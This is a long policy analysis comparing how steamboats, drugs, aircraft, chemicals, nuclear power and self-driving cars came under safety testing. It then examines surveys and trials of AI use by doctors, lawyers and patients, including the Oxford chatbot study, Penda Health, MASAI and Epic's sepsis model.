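| Cars | 1896, first American cars built in series | 1966 safety act | 70 | About 50,000 road deaths a year, and Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* | Makers certify that their own cars meet federal standards |
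| Industrial chemicals | 1857, synthetic dye in Britain | 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act | 119 | Lasting pollutants such as PCBs | Until 2016 the regulator had to find a risk |
| Nuclear power | 1957, Shippingport, Pennsylvania | 1954 Atomic Energy Act | −3 | No civil accident; the government already controlled the technology as a weapon | Operators had to show that a plant would not endanger the public |

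Five of the six technologies were in commercial use before any federal law required a safety test. The length of the delay depends on the starting date chosen. Counting from the Wright brothers' first flight would nearly double the delay for aircraft, and medicine has no real starting date. Even so, lawmakers have acted quickly on AI by comparison. The European Union's first duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply less than three years after ChatGPT appeared.

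The first federal safety law in the United States, passed in 1838, regulated steamboats. Some states had acted earlier. Alabama required inspections in 1826, by which time 41% of all the steamboats ever built had sunk or otherwise been destroyed, according to a calculation in Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Five more states followed, but the state laws covered only travel within each state. The 1838 federal law was also weak. According to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven boiler explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress passed the 1852 act. That act barred passenger steamboats from receiving their papers until they met its provisions.

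The laws' effect on safety is less clear. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a statistical study of explosions, deaths and traffic, finds that the 1852 law cut explosions sharply at first and that the 1838 law did not. But boilers had been getting steadily safer per passenger-mile from the beginning, and federal research may have helped more than federal rules. This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's general optimism, since an industry with hardly any regulation did learn to make boilers safer, although it learned while carrying passengers. Officials also made mistakes. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, describes a patented safety guard that the Treasury introduced under the 1852 Act and that failed.

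Aircraft came under safety regulation faster, partly because manufacturers and airlines asked for it. They doubted that many people would fly until someone vouched for the planes. Britain was even quicker. When it reopened civil flying in May 1919, after the First World War, its regulations already required a certificate of airworthiness for passenger aircraft.

Chemicals had the weakest testing rules. About 62,000 substances already in use stayed on the market when the 1976 law took effect. The maker of a new one had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency 90 days before starting production, but did not have to run safety tests first, and could go ahead unless the agency found grounds to stop it. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on asbestos, but a federal court threw out most of it in 1991. Congress waited until 2016 to require the agency to make a decision on each new chemical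 before production.

Private companies in the United States needed a licence before they could build a nuclear reactor because the government already controlled the technology for the sake of the bomb, rather than because it was especially cautious about safety. It had held a monopoly on nuclear technology since 1946, and when it let companies in, it did so by permit. In 1956 it allowed a company to start building the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, although its own expert committee saw too little evidence that the reactor could run there without danger to the public. Part of the core melted ten years later, but no one outside the plant was hurt.

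### How the United States came to test its drugs

American doctors had safely treated streptococcal infections with sulfanilamide tablets and powder for some time. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted the drug as a liquid. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that it would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company sent 633 shipments across the country.

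Nobody had tested Elixir Sulfanilamide for toxicity, and no law required anyone to. Its solvent, diethylene glycol, destroys the kidneys, and many of those it killed were children with sore throats. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, a history written for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), notes that a few simple animal tests or a look through the medical journals would have revealed the danger. A later medical history, *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995), puts the deaths at 105.

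The doctors who prescribed the elixir were not reckless by the standards of Narayanan and Kapoor's ladder, on which people first learn to trust a product in easier settings. One of them, who lost six patients, wrote that he had used the medicine for years before its newest form proved poisonous. His experience with the tablets could not have shown him that the elixir's solvent was toxic. The American Medical Association ran a voluntary scheme in which experts examined new drugs, but doctors prescribed the elixir although the association had not accepted it.

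The FDA put almost its whole field force of 239 inspectors and chemists on the search for the drug. They read thousands of order slips and questioned the firm's 200 salesmen, one of whom talked only after the Texas authorities had jailed him. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons, and those six caused the deaths. The FDA could seize the drug only because it was misbranded, since "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol and it didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no power to act.

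By then, a bill to replace the old drug law had sat in Congress for five years. *Part II* of the FDA's official history credits the public outcry with getting it passed. From 1938, a manufacturer had to prove to the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. But Clarke's *50 Years Ago* explains that a company could still start selling 60 days after it applied if the agency had not objected, and that companies routinely sent new medicines to doctors and asked them to try the drugs on patients.

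Thalidomide reached American patients through that gap. The sedative was already on sale in Canada and 20 European and African countries when an American company applied to market it, and the application went to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer at the FDA. She found the safety data incomplete and refused to approve it, despite mounting pressure from the company. In 1961 reports began to link the drug to severe birth defects, and thousands of children were born in other countries with missing or shortened limbs. Kelsey's refusal kept thalidomide off the American market, but the company had already given it, without the FDA's knowledge, to 1,200 doctors, some of whom treated pregnant women. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* counts 17 affected births in the United States.

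Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959, mainly about drug prices, but they got little attention in Congress. After the thalidomide disaster, both houses unanimously passed his bill, with new provisions drafted by the FDA. Under the 1962 amendments, a new drug could no longer go on sale just because the FDA had not objected. The agency had to approve it, and the manufacturer had to show through controlled trials that it worked. The FDA also had to review the effectiveness of drugs it had cleared since 1938.

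Both times, people had spent years drafting and lobbying for a bill before a disaster won it the votes to pass. Without a bill already written, the outrage might have produced a much worse law, or none. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, leaves out this earlier work when it describes the FDA's whole history as a series of scandals followed by laws. The thalidomide samples show that a rule about sales does not cover a product that its maker can describe as still on trial. Internal deployment of an AI model would escape such a rule in the same way.

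### Recombinant DNA, where the scientists stopped first

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, to DNA from another virus. He would then put the result into the bacterium *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. A colleague called to ask what would happen if the bacteria got out, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed how to splice genes into bacteria easily, so many other laboratories would soon be able to do the same.

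In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and on experiments that would insert DNA from tumour viruses. They also asked for caution with animal DNA. Nobody had fallen ill. As far as anyone knows, laboratories across the world complied.

About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that the more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be. Some work required bacteria so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory, and a few experiments stayed off limits. The National Institutes of Health turned these rules into guidelines in June 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared dangers did not appear.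 The first medicine made with recombinant DNA, human insulin, reached American patients in 1982, after the ordinary FDA review.

The geneticists' pause shows that a field can halt some research on suspicion alone, but the scientists gave up rather little. The pause lasted about seven months and covered a few kinds of experiment, at a time when no company had a product to sell. The researchers themselves were the people most likely to catch a dangerous bacterium. Most American laboratories in the field depended on one public funder, which could withdraw its money from anyone who broke the guidelines, though private companies followed them only voluntarily. No one can say whether the precautions prevented anything, since the experiments proved much safer than Berg had feared. AI developers in 2026 also have to worry about investors, customers and rivals, which the geneticists did not in 1974.

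### The Boeing 737 MAX

Proposals to license AI often take aviation as their model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed scheme for pre-market approval of frontier models, borrows mainly from how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new type of aircraft. The manufacturer proposes a design and agrees with the agency on a list of requirements, called the certification basis, and a test for each one. Prototypes then go through ground and flight tests, and the agency issues a certificate when it is satisfied that every requirement is met. *Certified Safe* points out that American commercial aviation had seen only two deaths since 2010, with over ten million flights a year.

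That figure predates the collision over Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people. It also leaves out the FAA's worst recent failure, because the aircraft crashed abroad.

Boeing designed the 737 MAX as an update of an aircraft that first flew in 1967, and the FAA certified it as a change to the existing type. The MAX's larger engines altered how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the aircraft was pitching up too steeply. The software relied on one sensor at a time. During flight testing, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful, and important FAA officials did not know about the change. Boeing also persuaded the agency to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

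American law lets the FAA delegate much of its certification work to the manufacturer's own employees, who check compliance on the agency's behalf while the manufacturer pays their salaries. The practice is old, and it exists because the agency could never employ enough engineers to examine every part. With the Boeing 737 MAX, it kept information from the FAA. The safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds if the plane's MCAS software activated by mistake. In a simulator session in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and described the result as catastrophic. Congressional investigators later found that several of the employees acting for the FAA knew about the session, and found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

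Faulty sensor readings set off the Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX before the United States did.

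The regime recovered. Investigators learned what had happened from the flight recorders, regulators grounded the fleet in America for 20 months, and Congress tightened the rules on delegation. But the regime had almost a century of practice, a clear product and well-understood physics, and it still missed a serious flaw once the company being tested controlled what the tester saw. Anyone who proposes that AI developers test their own models under an official's signature has to explain how the official would learn of a result like the pilot's ten-second response.

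### Self-driving cars, and the exception of social media

Narayanan and Kapoor's best case for careful adoption is self-driving cars. Of the four companies they compare, Waymo has the best safety record and reportedly a strong safety culture. Cruise deployed more aggressively and did worse. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and critics have often accused Tesla of using its customers as beta testers. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the companies' commercial success had matched their safety almost exactly, and that they thought the link was causal.

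Safety failures plausibly led to the end of Uber's and Cruise's self-driving programs. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was not watching the road. Uber sold the unit in 2020. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a woman about 20 feet after another vehicle knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

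Four companies are a very small sample for a correlation, though, and they differed in much besides safety. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and has had a patient and extremely rich parent company ever since. Uber sold its self-driving unit during the pandemic, while it was losing money on nearly everything. California's suspension hurt Cruise directly, before customers had much chance to punish it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the role of regulation as "small but helpful". It looks larger in Cruise's case, because the state could take away the company's permit.

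By the end of 2025 the comparison had mostly held up. Waymo had grown to hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week, and its published figures showed far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have on the same kinds of road. It also had to recall its software that December because its cars kept passing stopped school buses. Tesla fits the comparison less well, because it should have suffered more commercially by then if success depended on caution. A Florida jury ordered it to pay about $243 million in August 2025 over a death involving its driver-assistance system, but Tesla remained the world's most valuable carmaker, and it had opened a small robotaxi service in Texas that June with an employee in the front seat of each car.

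The case of self-driving cars is a better guide to machines whose mistakes cause physical damage than to chatbots. Robotaxis need permits, their crashes happen at a known time and place, and a company can stop its whole fleet. Even so, companies tested the cars partly on public roads, among people who had not agreed to it, and one of those people died.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give social media as the case that turned out differently. They think companies underplayed safety in the algorithms that choose what people see, and that competition made this worse, as TikTok's success pushed rivals to rely more on recommendations. They attribute the difference from transport to the difficulty of tracing harm to a feed and to the century or more that society has had to develop transport standards.

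That reason is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor because carmakers spent most of that century without any federal safety standard. As they note, nobody in the early decades regarded safety as the manufacturer's job. If careful testing of AI takes a similar time to arrive, their thesis will hold in the long run, but the objection will still hold for everyone alive now. Social media has moved somewhat faster. Facebook started in 2004, and the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services, including before they launch features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The platforms do the assessments themselves, and outside auditors check them afterwards.

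A doctor's private use of a chatbot is more like social media than a robotaxi, because a patient who gets the wrong treatment may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

### What testing regimes needed, and what AI has

Lawmakers found it easiest to require tests where harm was visible and traceable. The elixir's victims died within weeks, with the same unusual symptoms, after they had all taken a new product from one company. Boilers exploded in front of witnesses. Lawmakers took much longer to regulate chemicals that cause cancer decades later, in people exposed to hundreds of other chemicals, and the law they passed was weaker.

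AI harms vary in how easy they are to notice and trace. When a chatbot insults people in public, the failure is visible immediately, and the developer usually has the logs. A missed diagnosis can't be traced to a chatbot unless the doctor records that one helped. Attackers have good reason to hide which tools they used.

Harm from earlier dangerous technologies also tended to stay local. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this when they argue that countries have no reason to race each other in unsafe adoption of AI, which they compare to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. Countries did not race to build unsafe power stations, because a country that built one would mainly hurt itself, and public fear severely held the industry back. The comparison works for a hospital's triage system, but less well when many hospitals use the same model, because they will all have the same flaw at once.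 It works badly for a model that helps someone attack computers in another country, a case Narayanan and Kapoor set aside as misuse.

A regulator needs few enough producers to watch, and *Certified Safe* says AI meets this condition. Training a leading model cost over $100 million in 2024, so a rule that applied only above some threshold of computing power would cover few companies. But the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls over time. A 2023 model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. A fixed threshold would eventually miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover, and lowering it would give the regulator many more applicants to review.

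The regulator also needs staff. The AI Now Institute puts the FDA's 2024 budget at $7.2 billion and the Federal Trade Commission's 2023 budget at $430 million. Most AI regulation in the United States has come from the consumer-protection laws that the FTC enforces.

The most important factor in the cases that went well was that a cheap, informative test already existed. Inspectors could pump water into a boiler at more than its working pressure and see whether it held. Chemists could have given the elixir to a few animals. Nobody has an equivalent test for a frontier model. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a major history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argue in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that frontier AI fits pre-market approval poorly in several ways. The regulated product is hard to define because developers keep changing it and other companies build on it. Regulators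 would be deeply uncertain about the harms and unable to assign them reliable probabilities. The risks may spread to people who never used the product, and responsibility is divided among everyone from the developer to the final user.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, but they expect regulators to learn from lighter rules and better tests first. *Certified Safe* is more optimistic, but also ranks demonstrating safety among the most troubling problems, since someone has to write a complete list of requirements and then find an experiment for each. Its scheme would require approval before training as well as before release, partly because a thief could steal a model that no customer had used. Covert internal use remains one of its main enforcement worries.

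The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation* suggests that FDA-style testing works best for a particular application, where someone can check whether it is safe and effective for its purpose. Listing all the possible harms of the underlying general model in advance may be intractable, and the institute thinks the rules that protect the financial system from collapse may be a better guide for such models. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that tests belong near the point of use. Neither approach covers a doctor who consults a general chatbot directly.

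Unlike the other conditions, the burden of proof is something legislators can simply choose. Owners or makers of steamboats, drugs, aircraft and reactors eventually had to satisfy an official before they could carry passengers, sell the product or switch on the reactor. Where the burden stays with the regulator, as in the chemical industry, the regulator has to prove a danger using data that only the company can collect.

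### Which cases people remember

The evidence above comes from a handful of famous technologies, which make a poor sample. Historians write about boilers, elixirs and airliners partly because disasters and new laws followed. *State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* criticizes this habit and gives a counterexample. Boilers on land in Britain killed many people and prompted official inquiries and frequent demands for action, but did not lead to a system of government inspection. In the 1860s alone, nearly 500 explosions killed over 700 people. Instead, engineers and mill owners who had met in Manchester in 1854 founded a private association the following year to inspect members' boilers regularly, partly because a well-run boiler burned less fuel.

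The Manchester association fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that organisations look after their own safety, but the explosions of the following decade suggest that its reach was limited.

The sample also leaves out technologies that people feared too much. In their 2026 essay for the Knight Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan describe how the US government restricted exports of encryption software in the 1990s and proposed giving itself access to private messages, arguing that criminals would use strong encryption to hide. Court rulings and the executive branch eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping, so it would not appear in a table of dangerous technologies today. The sample also excludes thousands of inventions that never had a safety law because they never hurt enough people to need one.

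Steamboats, drugs and cars all went into serious use without any required safety test, and customers did not generally insist on one. Although the six cases are a biased sample, they are enough to show that organisations do not always require proof of safety before putting a technology to serious use. They cannot show how often people skip the test. Estimating that would require a list of technologies chosen without knowing how each turned out, and nobody in this debate has produced one.

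### When people can afford to learn from the first disaster

If new technologies usually arrived untested, then AI's arrival without testing is normal. That weakens part of the AI Futures Project's case, which treats the way chatbots bypassed institutions as a sign that AI is profoundly abnormal. The ease of access may well be new, however.

But the same history makes "normal" much less comforting, because normal technologies often got safety rules only after they had killed people. Anyone who finds this pattern acceptable for AI has to believe that the first disasters will be small enough to survive and clear enough to learn from.

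How bad a first disaster gets depends roughly on

harm before anyone reacts ≈ *r* × *h* × *T*,

where *r* is the number of people newly exposed each month, *h* is the chance that exposure seriously harms one of them, and *T* is the number of months before somebody traces the harm and stops it. The elixir was deadly, but *T* was only about six weeks, and few people had taken it. Thalidomide sold in West Germany for four years before its maker withdrew it, and the children it harmed across the world numbered in the thousands. Asbestos took decades.

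A popular AI product can have an enormous *r* from its first day. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, *T* might be very short for an obvious fault, because the developer can switch the model off for everyone at once, far faster than 239 inspectors could collect bottles, though *T* might be long for a subtle fault. If the developer has published the model's files for anyone to download, tracing the harm no longer stops it, because nobody can get the copies back.

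Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience programme makes sense in these terms, because compulsory incident reports and early-warning systems shorten *T* and stronger defences lower *h*. The plan is reasonable if AI accidents resemble boiler explosions, which were terrible for those on board but which others could learn from. The formula, however, assumes that someone is able to react, so the plan does not help with a disaster so large that nobody can apply the lesson. The AI Futures Project fears such a disaster from a system far more capable than people.

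Only a civilisation that has survived its past technologies can compile a table of them, so the table can never include a technology that ended its civilisation, and better research cannot fix this. Past recoveries, however many, are therefore weak evidence that a new technology's first disaster will be recoverable. For AI, that case has to rest on what the systems can do and how well people can contain them.

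## Surveys and trials of AI in high-stakes work

Surveys and trials give better evidence than the history of other technologies of how often people use AI for serious work before anyone has tested it there. Pollsters have asked thousands of workers what they use AI for, and researchers have tried it on real and imaginary patients. Both camps mostly quote the polls' headline figures, which depend heavily on whom the pollsters asked and what they counted.

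### More users, but still few hours

The figure of 40% of American adults comes from *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024), which found that 39% of people aged 18 to 64 used generative AI at work or at home in August 2024. Anyone who said they used it counted as a user, so a person who wrote poems with a chatbot counted the same as a lawyer who used one all day.

By the second quarter of 2026, the share had reached 61.8% (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*). Their current series also starts higher, at 44.6% for the summer of 2024, so it shows growth of 17 percentage points. Comparing the new figure with the old headline would overstate that growth as about 23 points.

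The estimated share of working hours in which AI helps has also changed. The original range was 0.5% to 3.5%, and a later draft by Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) gave 1% to 5%. *Does generative AI save time at work?*, on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, gives the latest figures. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of workers who had used AI for their job in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%. Over roughly the same period, the share of working hours in which AI helped rose from 4.1% to 6.3%.

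Dividing the hours by the users suggests that AI helped with roughly 15% of users' working time in 2024 and 16% in 2026, assuming they work about as many hours as everyone else. Most of the growth therefore came from new users. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, AI assists with about one working hour in sixteen, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow diffusion well.

We can't tell from the number of hours whether the work was dangerous, so it helps to know which tasks AI was used for. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 13,920 workers between August 2025 and May 2026, asking each of them which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation AI regularly helped with. It found that use was "widespread but shallow", with adoption rates above 20% in four out of five occupations but no higher than 70% for any single task.

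Some of the task results seem to show safety concerns slowing the adoption of AI. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary of the findings, notes that people who prescribe treatments use AI for that task much less than its capabilities would suggest. Only 10.4% of licensed practical nurses used AI, and nobody reported using it to help with a medical procedure.

The economists suggest that liability, privacy rules and the harm errors can cause may explain these gaps, but they did not test this. Medical secretaries, whose work is mostly clerical, also use AI far less than predicted (16.8% against 61%), so fear of harming a patient is unlikely to be the only reason. People use AI more than predicted to research laws and precedents, and about 80% of personal financial advisers use it for their job. Bad legal or financial advice can ruin someone, so whatever limits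 AI use in prescribing does not limit it in every high-stakes profession.

Surveys of firms give lower figures. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a very large sample of businesses about AI. In September 2023, fewer than 4% said they had used it in the past two weeks to produce goods or services, and about 10% said so two years later. In late 2025 the bureau began asking about use in any business function instead, and the share jumped to 17% or 18% and has risen further since. Workers report much more use. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) describes a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees in February 2026, in which half used AI at work and 13% used it daily.

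Part of the gap arises because most firms are tiny, while most employees work for larger ones. Managers who fill in the Census form may also not know what their staff type into their phones. If so, the firm series misses the kind of use that Alexander considers most important.

### Is it 76% of doctors, or 12%?

Alexander's figure of 76% for doctors' use of ChatGPT in clinical decisions almost certainly comes from a poll that the trade publication Fierce Healthcare and Sermo, a social network for doctors, published in October 2024, since the number, subject and date match. The poll had 107 respondents, according to epocrates' *The expanding role of AI chatbots in clinical decision-making* (2024). Much more importantly, it was open only to doctors who already used general-purpose language models, as the American Hospital Association explains in its summary, *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in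 Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024).

So the 76% is a share of users. To get a share of all doctors, one has to multiply:

share of doctors using chatbots for clinical decisions = share using chatbots at all × 0.76.

If a quarter of the country's doctors used chatbots at the time, the figure for all doctors would be 19%, and if half did, it would be 38%. Alexander's version would be right only if every doctor already used one.

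Narayanan and Kapoor's 12% comes from a much better sample, but they describe it loosely too. In the American Medical Association's 2024 survey of nearly 1,200 doctors, which Henry (2025) reported for the association in *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI*, 12% had adopted AI for "assistive diagnosis". Narayanan and Kapoor describe this as asking a chatbot for a second opinion, but the category could equally include software that marks suspicious spots on a scan. The question also asked what doctors incorporate into their practice, and a doctor who consults a chatbot between patients might not count that.

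The association's headline figure, that two thirds of doctors used AI in 2024, includes doctors who were unsure which applications their practice offered. Its later report, AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), splits the figure into 48% who used at least one application and 18% who were unsure. The new headline figure of 81% likewise combines 72% who use at least one with 9% who are unsure.

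Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that diagnostic use had grown by only one percentage point in a year is also out of date. In the 2026 survey, diagnostic use had reached 17% by January 2026, five points more than in the autumn of 2024. The biggest change was in another category, "summaries of medical research and standards of care", which went from 13% to 39%. This category may well include some clinical decisions, since a doctor might choose it after asking AI for the standard treatment for a pregnant patient with a kidney infection and then prescribing it. AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* mentions that OpenEvidence, a chatbot that answers such questions from medical journals, is used daily by 40% of American doctors, according to the company's own estimate.

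*General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* surveyed 1,005 British family doctors online in January 2025. A quarter used generative AI in their clinical work, and 27% of those users asked it for possible diagnoses. Verasight's *Physicians Survey*, with 840 respondents in 2025, found that 21% used some form of AI for clinical decision support and 54% used none.

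| Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 107 doctors who already used chatbots, 2024 (AHA) | General-purpose models in clinical decisions | 76% |
| Nearly 1,200 US doctors, 2024 (Henry) | Any AI for assistive diagnosis | 12% |
| 1,005 UK family doctors, 2025 (*General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*) | Generative AI to suggest diagnoses | About 7% |
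| 840 doctors, 2025 (Verasight) | Any AI for clinical decision support | 21% |
| 1,342 US doctors, 2026 (AMA) | Any AI for assistive diagnosis | 17% |
| The same 1,342 doctors (AMA) | AI summaries of research and standards of care | 39% |

In every row but the first, between about 7% and 20% of doctors said they used AI to help with diagnosis or similar decisions. Many more used it to look up treatments. Narayanan and Kapoor were much closer on the number, but the United States has roughly a million practising doctors, so even 17% would be about 170,000.

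The surveys also support Alexander's account of how chatbots get past institutions. Of the British doctors, 85% said their employer had not encouraged them to use generative AI and only 3% said it had forbidden it, so most employers had apparently not decided anything. Some 95% had no professional training in it. Similarly, in a survey of American doctors by Doximity, a professional network for doctors, 47% said their institution's process for making decisions about AI was still evolving, and 8% said it was clear and that they understood it. Doctors told CNN that many of their colleagues use chatbots their hospital has not authorised, sometimes uploading patients' records. In Germany, trainee family doctors interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* mostly used AI on their own, often for possible diagnoses in unclear cases, while their practices had adopted little of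 it.

In the Sermo poll of doctors, 97% said they vetted the answers in some way, three quarters of them with established clinical reference tools. In the AMA survey, 88% of doctors said that validation of safety and efficacy would be important in getting them to adopt an AI tool. These findings give Narayanan and Kapoor some support, but vetting individual answers doesn't validate the tool, and it does little to catch what the chatbot leaves out.

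### Lawyers, and patients on their own

Surveys of lawyers diverge for similar reasons. AI Futures Project cites a study by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in one year. That study counted any use of AI. The American Bar Association asked lawyers about AI tools in their firms and found a rise from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024. Both surveys show rapid growth, although the levels differ greatly.

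Lawyers are also unusual because their failures become public. A chatbot invents a precedent, the lawyer cites it, and the judge or the other side can't find it. This first made headlines in 2023, when a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. By late 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected several hundred such decisions from courts around the world. His collection can't be used to estimate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings contain correct AI research. But it does show that some lawyers still skip a check that takes a few minutes, despite the threat of public humiliation.

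In 2024, Stanford researchers put more than 200 questions to specialist legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. These tools also gave false or unsupported answers, between 17% and 33% of the time. The companies were already selling them to law firms, in some cases claiming that the tools had eliminated invented citations.

Patients can use AI for medical advice without anyone's approval. epocrates' *Millions of Americans now turn to AI for health advice* (2026) describes a West Health–Gallup survey which found that one in four American adults has used AI for advice about physical or mental health. Columbia University's *Paging ‘Dr. ChatGPT’* repeats OpenAI's own count that over 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health every day. Many of these questions must be trivial, but deciding whether chest pain needs an ambulance is as consequential as the decisions most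 doctors face in a day.

Doctors seem to hear little about their patients' use of AI. In the AMA survey, 30% thought most of their patients probably used AI, but only 8% said most of them mentioned it. Nearly half of the doctors never or rarely wanted patients to use AI to interpret radiology or pathology results.

Patients' use of chatbots is the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor's statement that nobody had seen rapid adoption in consequential tasks. Malpractice law and professional codes bind doctors, but not patients who consult a chatbot at home. The best defence is that people have looked up their symptoms on search engines for decades without anyone's approval, and that chatbots may well give better advice, a claim that can be tested.

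### What happened when researchers ran trials

In 2024, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested how well people make medical decisions with a chatbot's help. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. One group could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. Each of the other three groups got a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+).

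The chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same chatbots named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than people without a chatbot. Users left out important details and often failed to pick the right condition when the chatbot suggested several.

A test of the model alone would have suggested that it was an excellent medical adviser. This matters for pre-release testing because developers mostly measure medical ability by giving the model a question and marking its answer. However, the volunteers were pretending to be ill, and people in real pain may describe it either more or less carefully than they did. The first public version of the study appeared in April 2025, more than two years after people began asking ChatGPT about their health.

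A trial with doctors found a milder version of the same effect. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American doctors to work through difficult cases with either GPT-4 plus their usual references or the usual references alone. The median scores for diagnostic reasoning were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The trial therefore found no clear benefit or harm from giving doctors a chatbot, at a time when many of their colleagues were already using one.

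The most encouraging field trial took place at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. In early 2025, Penda and OpenAI studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Half the clinicians had AI Consult, a tool that used GPT-4o in the background to read their notes during the visit and show a green, yellow or red signal. Red meant the clinician should stop and read the warning. Independent doctors reviewed records from a random sample of visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

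The tool's design explains much of its success. Clinicians did not have to notice that they needed to ask a question, or think of one. Penda had dropped an earlier version that clinicians had to consult on purpose, and had coached staff to take the warnings seriously. Alexander uses a chatbot in a similar way, but that works only when the doctor remembers to ask.

Three things weaken the result. The reviewing doctors judged errors from the written record, and a tool that reads notes may improve the notes more than the care. When staff followed up with patients, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference too small to rule out chance. OpenAI also helped run the study of its own model. The study is still an example of what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by testing close to the point of use, because Penda tried the tool with half its clinicians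 before giving it to everyone.

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, was larger and measured something closer to patients' health. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which AI sorted scans by risk and most of the low-risk scans went to a single radiologist. Radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI group and found 29% more cancers. Because some of those extra cancers might never have caused harm, the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, which was enough to show that AI-supported screening was no worse.

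The final results came out in January 2026. The company behind the software had been selling it for years by then, but health services with large screening programmes did not simply switch to it. England's National Health Service, for instance, set up its own trial with nearly 700,000 women. This is a good example of the safety speed limit working.

### The sepsis model, tested after hospitals had bought it

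Epic built its sepsis model with records from about 405,000 hospital visits at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by the time researchers at the University of Michigan published the first large independent test in 2021. The researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, and patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays.

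At the threshold the hospital used for alerts, the model flagged 843 of the 2,552 cases. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases that it caught, was therefore

843 / 2,552 ≈ 33%.

The model also raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. Doctors had to check many false alarms for little benefit, because they were already treating most of the sepsis cases the model caught. Only 183 of the patients it caught, 7% of all those with sepsis, had not promptly received antibiotics.

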